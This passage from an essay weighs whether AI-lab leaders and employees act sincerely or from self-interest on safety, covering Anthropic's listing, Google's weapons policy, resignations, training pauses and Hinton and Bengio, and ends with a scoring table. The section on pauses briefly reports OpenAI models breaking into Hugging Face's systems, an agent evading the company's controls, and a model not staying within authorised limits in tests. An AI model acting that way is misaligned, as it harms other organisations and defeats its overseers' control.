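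The founders also gained more control before the listing. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found no special share for the founders in the first. In the final version, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a single share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, while an independent trust still elects most of the board. The founders could say this protects safety work from shareholders who only want profit, but it also protects the founders themselves. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, which can't be known until Anthropic misses one.

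### Google's promises about weapons

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on the understanding that the military would never use its AI. In 2018 DeepMind and its founders signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google published principles that ruled out building weapons. In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote an announcement removing that prohibition. By late April 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, with no binding limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance.

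This history comes from Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Turner, a safety researcher who spent months trying to stop the agreement, writes that Hassabis told staff the company's principles hadn't changed, although Hassabis himself had helped to remove the ban. Hassabis argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail.

His argument is more reasonable than the claim that nothing had changed. Russia invaded Ukraine after he signed the pledge, and many people who own no Google shares now take a more favourable view of military AI. This justifies allowing some military uses, but it doesn't explain why Google accepted a contract without enforceable limits. Turner had written 25 pages of possible terms and sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to two senior policy staff. They never told Turner what they thought.

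Hassabis's view of how to govern AI had also changed. He once tried to give DeepMind a partly independent board, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. Hassabis later said that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that it was better to have a seat at the table. He may have learned this from experience, but believing it also let him keep his job with a clear conscience. Turner points out that Hassabis had his seat when Google made the agreement, and that it produced no binding restriction.

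People outside Google also avoided confrontation. At a conference in Paris that February, Turner asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to support Anthropic publicly. Russell condemned the Pentagon's threat on stage, and his organisation promised its members a vote on a statement but never held one. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason, though people may have acted in ways he couldn't see. If he is right, outsiders can also become less willing to act on their principles when doing so is risky.

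### Letters and resignations

More than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI contracts. Turner knows of only one other person who left over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Some of the others may have thought they could do more good by staying, but the difference suggests that people give up much less by signing a letter than by resigning.

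Staff at AI companies also signed a letter on pacing AI in July 2026. Signing could annoy a manager, but an employee who asks the whole industry to slow down keeps their salary and shares, and isn't asking their own company to fall behind its competitors. The letter is therefore decent evidence that some staff are worried, but weak evidence that they would give up much because of that worry.

Turner gave up more. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account. He may have given up only a few months at Google, though, because he had been thinking about leaving since February and believes he would have left within a few months even if Google hadn't signed the agreement. He also objected to what Google allowed the military to do with AI, not to building it, so his resignation is weak evidence of whether staff believe the duty argument.

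Daniel Kokotajlo is a clearer case of someone acting on fear of AI itself. He left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise it or else lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, which made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the policy in May, OpenAI abandoned it, and he kept the shares.

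Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires when Anthropic listed its shares that November, according to AFP's report on Boursorama, *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

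However, Coxon kept the shares he had earned in three years at OpenAI. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he called them "blood money" at Stanford University on 9 November but admitted that he liked money. After people mocked him, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. His resignation is strong evidence of sincerity because he gave up the Anthropic shares before he was famous. The later promise is weaker evidence because by then keeping the OpenAI shares would have damaged his reputation.

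Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that it sometimes seemed to have an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. We would expect this if staff were exaggerating a real threat because it gave them a reason to continue. One employee's impression after four months can't establish that they were, and a threat can look exaggerated to someone who has already decided to leave.

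Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger probably meant it, since the admission was embarrassing for his employer and came shortly before it sold shares. But he stayed at Anthropic, which suggests that people can recognise the danger quite clearly and still believe they should help to build AI. If anything is biased, it may be their view of what to do about the danger.

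Money may also matter less to some staff than outsiders assume. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic created special voting shares for employees and distributes them almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged shares has less financial reason to defend the company, but still has a career there and would find it painful to conclude that years of work had made the world more dangerous.

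### Pauses and a shelved release

In the summer of 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it announced a broader pause after another agent evaded the company's controls. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. These decisions followed new evidence and delayed products, as one would expect if OpenAI were updating its views honestly.

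A company acting only out of self-interest would have done much the same. A carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes even if it cares only about profit, and OpenAI could hardly ignore agents that were attacking other companies. Mission Local reported that politicians were also discussing new laws and even AI kill switches. The delay was short, too. OpenAI had released its successors, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by the time Mowshowitz's *AI #196* came out in late November. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI responds to incidents, but they don't show what it would do about a danger that had not yet hurt its reputation.

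Anthropic's delays are harder to judge because it announced them largely on its own initiative. It disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) notes that Anthropic presented such delays to investors as a business risk. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that training would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. He also said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build a better one, and asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

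The critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The author still believes something moved, because lying in a prospectus is legally risky. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

The delay may have cost Anthropic little compared with its revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would raise sales by 10% and arrives six weeks late, the lost sales would be roughly $800 million, or about 5% of that quarter's revenue.

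1. Anthropic loses about $0.13 billion a week for six weeks, or roughly $0.8 billion.
2. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, so a 7% rise would add around $90 billion to its value.
3. If the announcement caused even a hundredth of that rise, shareholders gained more than the delay cost them.

This leaves out the danger of falling behind. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so losing its lead for several months could be far more expensive. Customers may also leave. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that promises to slow down had already unsettled some start-up customers. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its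 Mythos model from February to June. If so, that delay was a greater sacrifice than the one he announced in November, though it received less attention at the time.

### Two scientists on their own past reasoning

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, have both said they should have worried sooner. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He used to answer questions about dangerous research by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark about things that are "technically sweet", but he had stopped by then.

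Hinton said he changed his mind because language models had improved so quickly. He no longer thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away. This looks like an honest response to evidence. But he was 75, wealthy and ready to retire, so he had much less to lose by accepting the new conclusion than a researcher of 30. He said he left so that he could speak without considering the effect on Google, which suggests he thought his job limited what he could say. He may not have noticed if it also affected what he believed.

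Bengio, a professor rather than an employee of a frontier company, wrote an essay on the psychology of AI researchers in August 2023. He said he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years without taking them seriously enough, and that researchers find it hard to accept that work they are proud of could do great harm. His account is probably the best first-hand description of motivated reasoning in the field. It also supports the suspicion that pride can bias researchers as much as money can.

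Such memories may still be unreliable. In a 1975 study, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Someone who now thinks AI is dangerous may similarly remember the old warnings as more convincing than they seemed at the time. If the arguments were weak in 2013, Bengio was right to set them aside and is now blaming himself unfairly. Both men have also become famous for their warnings, so they too have positions to protect.

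Hindsight also distorts how we judge other people's sacrifices. Kokotajlo's decision and Anthropic's defiance of the Pentagon both look safer than they were, because he kept his shares and the company flourished. Coxon's sacrifice looks larger because Anthropic's listing succeeded. The table therefore scores each decision by what the people making it could have expected at the time.

| Case | Did it suit them at the time? | Did private words differ from public ones? | Did it follow new evidence? | What fits best |
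|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI becomes closed, 2018–2023 | Yes | Yes, about how long openness would last | Partly | Strategic speech, along with a sincere early worry |
| Brockman's assurances to Musk, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Partly, because OpenAI needed more computing power | Strategic speech |
| OpenAI releases open weights, 2025 | Yes | Unclear; Altman had privately noted commercial uses in 2022 | Yes, DeepSeek's success | Self-interest and honest updating fit equally well |
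| Musk moves from a pause letter to xAI, 2023 | Yes | Unknown | Unclear | Self-interest, sincere or not |
| Meta closes one model and opens another, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Unclear | Self-interest, sincere or not |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Partly, because rivals had not followed | Motivated reasoning or honest updating |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | No | No sign of it | No change of position | Sincere commitment |
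| Google drops its ban on weapons work, 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Partly, because of the war in Ukraine | Motivated reasoning or honest updating |
| Staff letters, 2026 | Slightly against | Unknown | Partly | Sincere worry, at low cost |
| Kokotajlo resigns, 2024 | No | No sign of it | Yes, by his account | Honest updating |
| Turner resigns, 2026 | No | No sign of it | Yes, Google's contract | Sincere commitment |
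| Coxon resigns, 2026 | No, though he kept his OpenAI shares at first | No sign of it | Yes, by his account | Honest updating |
| OpenAI pauses training and shelves a release, 2026 | Partly | Unknown | Yes, its own incidents | Honest updating under pressure |
| Anthropic delays training, 2026 | Unclear | No, but it stressed different things to investors and the public | Partly | Unclear |
| Hinton and Bengio change their minds, 2023 | Mostly not | Unknown | Yes, better language models | Honest updating, perhaps after years of motivated reasoning |
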